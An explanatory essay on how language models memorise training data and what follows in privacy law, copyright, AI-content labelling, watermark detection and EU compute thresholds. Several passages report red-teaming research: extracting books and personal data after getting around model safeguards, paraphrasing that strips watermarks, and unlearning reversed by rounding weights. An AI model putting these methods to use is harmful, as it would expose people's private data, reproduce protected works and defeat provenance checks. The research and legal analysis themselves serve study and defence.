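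Companies usually offer their strongest models only through a service that can refuse requests or block answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with requests to continue *Harry Potter*, and the researchers recovered 77% and 70% of the book in long, nearly exact blocks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers got around their safeguards. Claude then produced 96% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. Extraction failed in other cases, so these figures don't describe books in general.

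Models memorise famous books easily because the web is full of copies and quotations. Most personal records are not repeated like this, which should protect most patients, though a hospital file may contain the same discharge letter several times if each department saved its own copy.

### Personal data in models

Nasr and colleagues also looked for personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in the text they extracted from ChatGPT. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked, about 17% contained personal data that the model had memorised. These outputs came from an attack designed to make the model repeat training data, so the 17% figure does not measure the risk in an ordinary conversation.

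How much a model memorises about one person can depend on other people's data. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding some people's personal details to the training data could increase memorisation of other people's details by up to 7.5 times. Some details could be extracted only later in training, after the model had learned from similar-looking ones. So if a hospital tests a model and then trains it further on new patients' records, it needs to test again for earlier patients' details as well as the new ones.

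Developers can also train models that memorise much less. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy at *ε* = 2. Google prompted it with the openings of training passages and detected no memorisation. The privacy guarantee covers each sequence of about 1,000 tokens, not each person. The model was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A hospital that needs a model for one narrow task may accept the lower capability, but a company selling a general assistant probably won't.

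### Hamburg's argument that weights hold no personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data, so storing one is not processing under the GDPR. Under this view, people could still demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Developers would still need a legal basis for training on personal data.

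According to the paper, training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relations between them. On this account, a fragment of a surname does not relate to anyone, and the weights don't link fragments to a particular person as a customer number does. The description of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A text file also consists of units that mean nothing separately, and people can read it because software restores their order. Llama 3.1 70B can do the same with the tokens of almost a whole novel. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB also accepts that information can relate to a person even if it takes some processing to reveal the connection.

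Hamburg also argued that a model's output can match a real person by coincidence, so a match doesn't prove that the model stored anything. This is a good objection to weak evidence, since a model will sometimes correctly guess the birthday of someone it has no data on. But coincidence can't explain hundreds of long passages reproduced exactly, or an unusually spelled email address next to the right postal address.

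Hamburg's remaining premise is that attacks on models generally don't count as a means of identification under *Breyer*, which excludes means that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. This is probably still right for an unknown patient whose letter appeared once among billions of documents. It is much less convincing for people whose details are all over the web, since Nasr and colleagues paid about two cents for each passage they extracted. The premise also can't support a conclusion about all language models, because the effort an attack requires differs so much between them.

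### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both likelihoods are assessed considering all the means that the controller or others are reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about particular people, such as one that imitates a named person's voice, can't qualify as anonymous.

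Regulators decide case by case. The opinion lists what they may look at, including how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks such as membership inference. The developer has to document all this.

The evidence on books supports deciding case by case, since Llama 3.1 70B contains one novel and hardly any of another. It is less clear how a developer could show that the likelihood is insignificant. Suppose a company trains a model on data about a million people, tests 10,000 of them at random and extracts nothing. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the attack would work for fewer than about 3 people in 10,000. That still allows for up to about 300 people in the full data, and another attack might expose more. If regulators hold models to the EDPB's rule for datasets, which protects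 every person, testing alone will rarely be enough for a large model.

Hamburg's rule is far easier to apply, which is probably its main attraction. It would not require a company to find and correct one person's details in billions of weights, which no company can realistically do. That difficulty is a reason to adjust what the law requires of model developers, but it doesn't show that the weights contain no personal data. The EDPB's position fits the evidence better, though developers may be unable to prove they have met its standard.

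The hospital can meet the test for some models. Its formula for predicting length of stay from age has only two weights, too few to store a discharge letter. A language model trained on all its letters would be personal data until the hospital showed otherwise. A model that would fail the test if the hospital published its weights may pass if only a few researchers can query it in a secure environment. Once the weights were public, anyone could attack them for years, using methods that don't exist yet.

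### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

The same question arises in copyright law, where the issue is whether the weights reproduce a work. This has become central to disputes over AI because, as TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* explains, rightholders need another argument if training turns out to be legal. If the model is a copy, releasing it may infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper note that each download of the weights would also make a new copy, even if nobody used the model to produce the work.

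Two courts ruled on whether a trained model contains its training data within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce them, and the court thought the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that memorising the lyrics in the weights was itself a reproduction, and that the outputs were further infringements. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts.

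OpenAI had relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them. The court accepted that this exception can cover training but held that it doesn't cover memorisation. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) stresses this distinction in response to commentators who read the judgment as a ban on training without a licence. The distinction makes sense in principle, since finding patterns in songs doesn't require storing their lyrics. In practice, developers can't fully predict what a model will memorise, so they may not know whether training was lawful until it is over.

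In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not a copy of them.

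| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the weights | Simple prompts produced the lyrics | Getty didn't argue that the weights held its photographs |
| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in any form? | Did Stability bring an infringing copy into the UK? |
| Ruling on the model | It contains reproductions of the lyrics | It is not an infringing copy |
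| Appeal | Still under way in July 2026 | The judge gave permission in December 2025 |

The rulings differ in large part because the facts differed. GEMA showed that the model reproduced particular works, whereas Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because works had been copied in making it, even if it contained none of them. The London court rejected that argument. It did not have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a particular photograph is an infringing copy.

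The statutes also differ. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so GEMA could claim that the weights themselves were reproductions. Getty had to rely on British rules on importing and dealing in infringing copies, because the training had taken place abroad. But British law also treats storing a work electronically as copying, so the statute alone wouldn't prevent an English court from agreeing with the Munich court on similar facts.

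Some disagreement about theory remains. The Munich court thought it enough that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that someone could extract them by technical means. The London judge described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, but nobody in her case claimed that the model had memorised the works in question. Given evidence of memorisation, an English court might well reach the same result as the Munich court.

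### Who produces the copy

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court extended its reasoning to music, ruling largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose AI generates songs, in a case about six hits including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, the court held that fixing works as probability values is a reproduction "in any form". Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs, but the court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same. Since Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches, one output per work was enough. The ruling was not final when the music site laut.de reported it in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

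Critics think this approach overlooks the user. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) accepts that a model encodes information about its training data, but denies that this makes the model a copy in the legal sense. It points out that the user starts the process, words the prompt and supplies information. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* would treat the model as a neutral tool, make the user mainly responsible for infringing outputs, and require providers only to take reasonable precautions.

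A model's output is stronger evidence that it contains its training data when the user supplies less of the text. If someone pastes in half a song and tries hundreds of prompts to get the next line, the user is responsible for much of the result. If someone types the first few words of a novel and gets the rest, the text can only have come from the model. The user's choice to ask for it may affect who should pay damages, but not whether the weights contain the novel.

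Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to settle on a test of this kind, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. No American court had decided the point when they wrote, though two had rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative of everything it was trained on. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but the test doesn't simply favour them, since Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, though not of *Sandman Slim*. The test's weakness is that "straightforward" depends on the methods available, so a model could come to count as containing a copy because someone finds a better prompt. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy.

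### What the EU's highest court may decide

The EU's Court of Justice could settle for all member states whether a trained model contains its training data, but its first case on generative AI may not. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher alleges that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models, and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

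An Advocate General gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised on 3 November that the training questions are inadmissible because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the use covered by the publisher's special right. He still discussed training, including the status of the trained model, but reserved the right to refine his views in later cases.

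*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception usually covers training. Developers must not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect rightholders' machine-readable opt-outs.

His main advice concerns answers that the chatbot bases on articles it retrieves from the web when asked a question. Such an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably copies so much of an article's wording that nobody needs to read the original. It can also infringe if the chatbot got past a paywall or a block on automated copying. Retrieved text can appear in an answer without being in the model's weights, so an answer that repeats an article doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Anyone testing a chatbot for memorisation has to switch retrieval off or otherwise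 rule it out as the source.

The judges had begun deliberating by early November, with no date set for judgment. If they follow Szpunar and answer only the questions about the chatbot, the legal status of works memorised in a model's weights will remain unsettled at EU level until another case reaches the court, perhaps from the German appeals.

### What filters and unlearning change

When a trained model reproduces something it shouldn't, companies can respond in two ways. An output filter checks each answer and blocks those that match protected text. Unlearning adjusts the weights so that the model no longer produces the text.

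A filter doesn't change the model's weights. It can prevent most accidental disclosures, but only while the company controls access. Someone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters also miss near-copies. In 2022, Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every exact match with the training data, and the model still leaked passages with small changes. Ahmed and colleagues extracted only 4% of *Harry Potter* from GPT-4.1, but the model had refused to continue, so that figure is weak evidence of how much of the text is in the weights.

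Whether a filter helps legally therefore depends on which rule applies. It helps with the part of the EDPB's test that concerns queries, but not with direct extraction by someone who holds the weights. Under the Munich court's theory, a filter could prevent further infringing outputs, but the model would still contain the reproduction. The result under Lemley and Cooper's test is less clear, because a work might not be straightforward to extract from a filtered service but would be if the company published the same weights.

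Unlearning changes the weights, but often not enough to remove the text. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 and found that when a method also tried to preserve the model's general abilities, the model kept on average 21% of what it was supposed to forget. When the researchers rounded the weights to fewer digits, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper computers, the share rose to 83%. The methods had apparently moved the weights just far enough to hide the material, and rounding moved many of them back.

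Removing one person's data can also expose somebody else's. Borkar and colleagues found that when they removed some personal details from the training data and retrained, the new model memorised other details that the old one had not. A hospital that retrains its model because one patient objected would have to test again whether the new model has memorised the remaining patients' data.

Retraining without the data is still the only dependable way to ensure that the weights no longer reflect it. This takes less than a second for the hospital's two-weight formula but can cost many millions of dollars for a large commercial model, so a company that receives a single complaint will almost always choose a filter. The company can do more before training starts. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorised text about ten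 times less often.

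## Paraphrased and edited content

People often change a model's text before publishing it. Four cases show why it can be hard to tell which rules still apply to edited or paraphrased text. A press officer asks an AI system for an article about her town's flood defences and corrects a few words. A student writes an essay and has an AI polish it. A blogger has one model paraphrase what another wrote. A website has a model closely paraphrase a newspaper's copyrighted article.

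Copyright restricts a paraphrased or edited text if it reproduces enough of an author's expression. Labelling laws apply mainly because an AI produced or changed the text, even if nothing in it belongs to anyone else.

### Facts, wording and similarity

Copyright protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. Suppose the newspaper reports that the mayor presented the flood budget on Tuesday, reading it "like a man checking his own ransom note". Anyone may report that he presented the budget on Tuesday. If the website writes that he "studied the figures like a hostage reading the demand for his release", it shares hardly any words with the article but copies the reporter's comparison. Rewording a state secret helps much less, because the law protects the fact itself.

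To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant copied from the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Two reporters who independently write the same sentence don't infringe each other's copyright. Copyright is therefore a content rule that applies only to material derived from the source.

Judges have never found an exact line between ideas and expression. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand observed that a play can be described in more and more general terms, from its full dialogue to a bare statement of its theme, and that at some point the description covers only ideas. Both works in that case were about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry, and he held that anyone could use that premise. Federal courts in California now compare specific elements such as plot,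 dialogue and sequence, then consider whether an ordinary reader would find the works similar. Those in New York rely more on the ordinary reader's impression, but set aside unprotected material such as facts when a work contains a lot of it.

American authors also control derivative works, which include translations, abridgments and any other form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" a work. Courts generally still require substantial similarity to the original, though that definition could describe every paraphrase. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge dismissed a claim that all of ChatGPT's answers were infringing derivatives of the books it was trained on, because the authors hadn't pointed to any answer that resembled their books.

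The closest precedent for the website's paraphrase is *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), in which a New York appeals court considered English abstracts of Japanese business news. The court held that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the original articles almost sentence by sentence and in the same order, but that those sharing little beyond the facts did not.

### AI summaries in court

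Judges in New York have started to apply these tests to AI. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries of its articles. In October he let novelists pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a jury could find that it reproduced the book's plot, characters and themes. In November, Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers pursue a claim against the AI company Cohere. The publishers alleged that its summaries followed the structure and style of their articles closely enough to replace them.

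The different results make sense because a novelist invents the events of a novel, while a reporter doesn't invent facts such as the mayor's budget. A detailed plot summary can therefore take protected expression even in entirely new words. The October and November rulings decided only that the claims could continue, not whether fair use, the American exception for uses such as criticism and research, would excuse the summaries.

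European law applies a different test but leads to a similar result. In *Mio and konektra* (December 2025), a dispute about furniture, the EU's Court of Justice held that a copy infringes if it recognisably reproduces creative elements of the work, and that a similar overall impression isn't decisive. The Advocate General's advice on Google's chatbot also depended on whether an answer recognisably copies an article's wording.

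The other three cases raise fewer copyright problems. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that text generated from prompts alone has no copyright, but that people can own their contributions and don't lose protection by using AI as a tool. The press officer therefore owns the copyright in her corrections at most, while the student keeps the copyright in the essay. The blogger probably infringes nobody's copyright, unless the first model's output contained text copied from a human author. In that case, a second paraphrase might still be too close to the original.

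### Who has to mark or label AI text in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, which offer AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. A provider must mark its system's output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. A deployer must visibly label deep fakes and text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

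These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which is separate from the disputed GDPR amendment, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, but only with the marking duty. That grace period has now expired, and a provider that doesn't mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies have to comply before the EU has finished the common technical standards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

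The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing and for systems that don't substantially alter what the user puts in. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these exceptions to grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so does paraphrasing that changes "style, structure and meaning". Elsewhere, the guidelines require a mark for a material change to meaning, style or intent, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes the style probably needs one too. Text that mixes human and AI writing counts as synthetic. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice may read the exceptions differently.

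A deployer doesn't have to label a text if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must deal with the substance and at least check the facts, so the press officer's few corrections aren't enough. But if she checks every claim and the town takes editorial responsibility, the article needs no visible label, even if she changes nothing. This exception fits the aim of preventing deception, since readers have someone to hold to account, but it means readers can infer little from a missing label about who wrote the text. If an AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

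| Case | US copyright | EU mark by the AI's provider | EU visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press officer lightly edits AI text | She owns at most her changes | Required when the AI generates the text | Required, unless someone reviews the substance and takes responsibility |
| AI polishes a student's essay | The student keeps the copyright | Not required for grammar and minor style; required for a substantive rewrite | Not required for an unpublished essay |
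| Second model paraphrases AI text | Probably no infringement, unless the first text copied someone | Required from the second provider for a substantial paraphrase | Required for professional publication on a public matter, with the same exception |
| Model closely paraphrases an article | Infringes if too much expression remains and fair use doesn't apply | Required for a substantial paraphrase | Required for professional publication on a public matter, with the same exception |

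A label doesn't affect the copyright problem in the last case. The European Commission expects authorities to apply only copyright law when judging whether content is illegal, regardless of how it is marked. Article 50 also doesn't require the website to name the newspaper.

Because of the exemption for translation, an entirely machine-written article can end up without a mark even though both companies followed the guidelines. Suppose the press officer puts her AI article through a translation system. Translation replaces nearly every word, so the first provider's mark may be lost, and the translation provider doesn't have to add its own. If the article is about a public matter, the guidelines suggest that anyone who publishes it without human review has to label it, because they list a translated article as exempt from labelling only after such review.

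### Labelling in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to any of the four cases. It requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. From 2027, large platforms will also have to show users any provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it.

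China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. Providers of AI writing services must add a visible notice to text that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content). People who post AI-generated content must declare it. The measures have no express exception for light polishing, so the student's essay could need a label in China even though it would not need a mark in the EU.

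The Chinese rules also cover missing labels. If a platform finds AI metadata in a file, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content suspected AI-generated. These grades reflect uncertainty better than a yes or no, although readers may not notice the difference between "possibly" and "suspected".

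### Signed provenance records

Two technologies support these rules. One is a signed record attached to the file. The main standard for these records comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. Software that supports C2PA creates a manifest, which lists statements such as "an AI model generated this image" or "someone cropped it". The software includes a hash of the content in the manifest and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the content, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and anyone who checks the file can see the mismatch.

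Legitimate edits also change the hash, so editing software that supports the standard writes a new manifest and lists the earlier file as an ingredient. If a designer puts an AI-generated sky into a photograph, the new manifest can list both images, along with their own manifests. A reader can then follow the history back as far as the manifests go. The signature proves who signed the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true or complete.

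In principle, records like these suit the four cases because they could show that the student wrote the essay and the AI only polished it, but they work best for images and documents. Someone who copies a paragraph from a PDF into an email leaves the PDF's metadata behind. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way to comply with Article 50, assumes that free-form text, such as a chat message, can't carry metadata. Images can also lose their metadata, and fact-checkers then have to try each AI provider's detector in turn, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Companies that have signed the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

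### How a text watermark works

For free-form text, the code relies on watermarks, which survive copying because they are in the choice of words. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark the text its Claude models write.

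One common method, usually called KGW, uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half before each token. The model slightly favours green tokens, which readers don't notice. A detector with the key recreates the divisions and counts. In a text by anyone else, about half the tokens should be green. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the score

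*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

gives the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

Suppose 70% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. A text of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, then has about 140 green tokens and a score of 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million ordinary texts of that length would reach that count by chance. A text of 50 tokens has about 35 green tokens, a count that about one in 300 ordinary texts of that length would reach. A university that used this lower threshold to check thousands of short answers would accuse several innocent students.

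For this reason, the code doesn't require watermarks in texts shorter than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that watermarks in somewhat longer free-form texts can still be less reliable, and lets companies restrict detectors for such texts to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. An ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check a pasted paragraph for a watermark.

### What survives editing, paraphrase and translation

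Light editing usually leaves a watermark detectable. *ByteMark* (2026) tested five watermarks after randomly deleting about 15% of the words, and separately after inserting random tokens equal to 15% of the text. For four of them, including KGW and Google's SynthID, the AUC stayed above 0.95, so marked texts nearly always scored higher than human ones. The detection rate could still be low in practice, because a threshold set on unedited text may not suit edited text. Even so, the press officer's few corrections probably wouldn't hide the mark.

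Paraphrasing changes most of the tokens. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), another model paraphrased watermarked texts from two language models, staying close to the original meaning. The detector then found the watermark in 34.9% of the texts from one model and 57.0% of those from the other. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had never had a watermark.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports worse results. After paraphrasing, SynthID's detector missed 58 of the 59 texts it had previously detected, and its false-positive rate was 5.4%. But the study's KGW detector found only 30% of unaltered texts with a KGW watermark, which suggests that the texts were unusually difficult or the setup was weak. The study also cites earlier research in which SynthID's detection rate was 49.8% after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. Detection rates after paraphrasing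 can thus range from almost zero to about 50%, so no single figure can describe how reliable watermarks are.

| Change | Signed record | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the text elsewhere | Usually lost | Intact |
| Light editing | Kept if the software updates it | Usually detectable in longer texts |
| Paraphrase by a second model | Kept only if the software lists the original as an ingredient | Often lost |
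| Translation | Kept only if the software lists the original as an ingredient | Mostly lost in the SynthID test |

The code requires companies to make their marking robust to paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as is technically feasible. On this evidence, that limit allows much marked text to go undetected after it is paraphrased or translated. The second model's provider should add a new mark to a substantial paraphrase, so the blogger's text may still carry a mark, though not the one from the model that wrote the original.

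### Detectors that need no mark

Schools and publishers often use detectors that look for typical features of AI writing instead of a watermark. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several of these detectors on academic texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some wrongly flagged less than 1% of the texts, while others flagged nearly all of them.

The best commercial detectors rarely mistake purely human writing for AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted, but Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" counted too. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging any one essay, independently of the others, an applicant who submits four has a 3.9% chance of having at least one wrongly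 flagged.

Polished text is much harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI had refined human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. These results are correct if the user wants to know whether an AI changed the abstracts, but a university would be wrong to conclude that an AI wrote them. Some of the edits may have been minor enough for the EU's exemption from marking.

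General language models have the same problem when people use them as detectors. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly recognised 99.2% of human-written Arabic articles, but 87.0% after another model had polished a quarter of the text. Polishing can also make detectors less likely to flag human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. After an AI had revised the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%.

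### What a mark can prove

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 articles, of which 700 are written by people and 300 are watermarked AI texts that a second model has paraphrased without adding a mark. If the detector finds 35% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it flags 105 AI texts and 7 human ones. Of the 888 articles it doesn't flag, 195 are AI texts, so an article that passes still has a 22% chance of having come from an AI, compared with 30% before the test. Passing would be even weaker evidence if some of the texts came from models with no watermark, or with one that the editor can't check.

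A detected mark is better evidence, since 94% of the flagged articles in this example are AI texts. But it shows only that some AI wording is probably present, not how much. If 70% of the watermarked tokens are green and a share *s* of the text is watermarked, the score is about 0.4*s*√*T*. Suppose the press officer keeps 300 tokens of her AI draft and writes 700 herself. The 1,000-token article would score about 3.8, the same as a 90-token note written entirely by AI. A long, mostly human article can therefore trigger a detector more easily than a short AI-written one.

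This hardly matters for Article 50, because mixed text counts as synthetic and the law requires only a sign that an AI was involved, but it does matter when a school or an employer takes the same mark as proof of who did the work. Schnell distinguishes between judging whether a text reads like machine writing, establishing how it was made, and vouching for who wrote it and in what circumstances. A watermark helps to establish how a text was made, but no analysis of a finished essay can certify that the student wrote it alone.

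More detailed labels would help. The first draft of the EU code required deployers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped that requirement and kept separate icons for generated and modified content as an option, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The European Commission's code also allows detectors to report how much of a text is AI-made and where, but doesn't require them to. This seems a missed opportunity for long documents, where such a report would be most reliable and a single "AI" result is most likely to mislead. Short texts may not contain enough tokens for it to work. A teacher who finds a mark in an essay should therefore look at the student's drafts and talk about the work before reaching a conclusion.

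## Distilled and modified models in AI safety law

AI safety laws cover powerful models, and mostly identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company can distill a model by training a new one on millions of the original's answers. The new model can gain much of the original's ability with far less computation, so it may stay below a threshold that the original exceeded.

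### Why the laws count computation

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

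The Act gives no number for the lower tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one, 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and wanted a test that small companies could apply easily. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so they usually know before training starts whether they will pass a threshold. For most large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

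*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion weights reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify as general-purpose. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs.

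Distilled models are likely to need these exceptions more than other models. Compute predicts ability fairly well among models that learn in similar ways from similar data. But a distilled model learns from answers that already reflect its teacher's training, so it needs less compute to reach a given level of ability.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The thresholds seem unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from late July, still gives 10²³ as the current figure and lists no change to either threshold among the AI Omnibus amendments.

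### When a modified model counts as a new one

Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It later fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes such later work as "never a new model". The developer has to keep its documentation up to date, but it doesn't have to start again with each version.

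The guidelines don't settle how this rule applies to distillation. They mention it, along with merging models and rounding their weights, as a technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. But if the developer trains a small student from scratch on the large model's answers, the student has a large pre-training run of its own. That suggests it is a separate model, which the developer must check against the thresholds separately. The question matters most when the large model is in the upper tier, because a student that counted as the same model would be in that tier too.

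An outsider who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the model's size stays the same, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so an outsider would have to train the 30-billion-weight model on more than about 3.3 trillion tokens to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens uses 0.1% of the original compute. The same training run can therefore have different legal results depending on who carries it out, much as coded records can be personal data for a hospital but not for an institute.

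If an outsider doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. In the example, a third of the original compute is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the test is 18 times stricter for an outsider who doesn't know the original figure. That gives outsiders a good reason to ask the original developer for it.

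An outsider who passes the threshold has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one keeps that status, and the outsider takes on the extra duties and must notify the Commission. When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it thought few modifications would be large enough to meet the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether several smaller modifications add up. If they don't, a company could make four modifications of 10% each and stay below the threshold.

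The bigger problem is that the one-third test measures the compute used to modify a model instead of the modification's effect. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little compute and still make it much more dangerous. The European Commission can in principle deal with this, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. But its *General FAQ* says companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company could reasonably conclude that modifications below that threshold are always exempt.

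### Counting a student's compute

Under the guidelines, the compute total for the lower tier includes only the computation that directly updates the model's weights. The total for the upper tier also includes computation used for other work that improves the model's capabilities, including generating synthetic training data.

If a student model with 30 billion weights is trained on 2 trillion tokens generated by a much larger teacher, its own training takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is above the lower threshold and far below the upper one.

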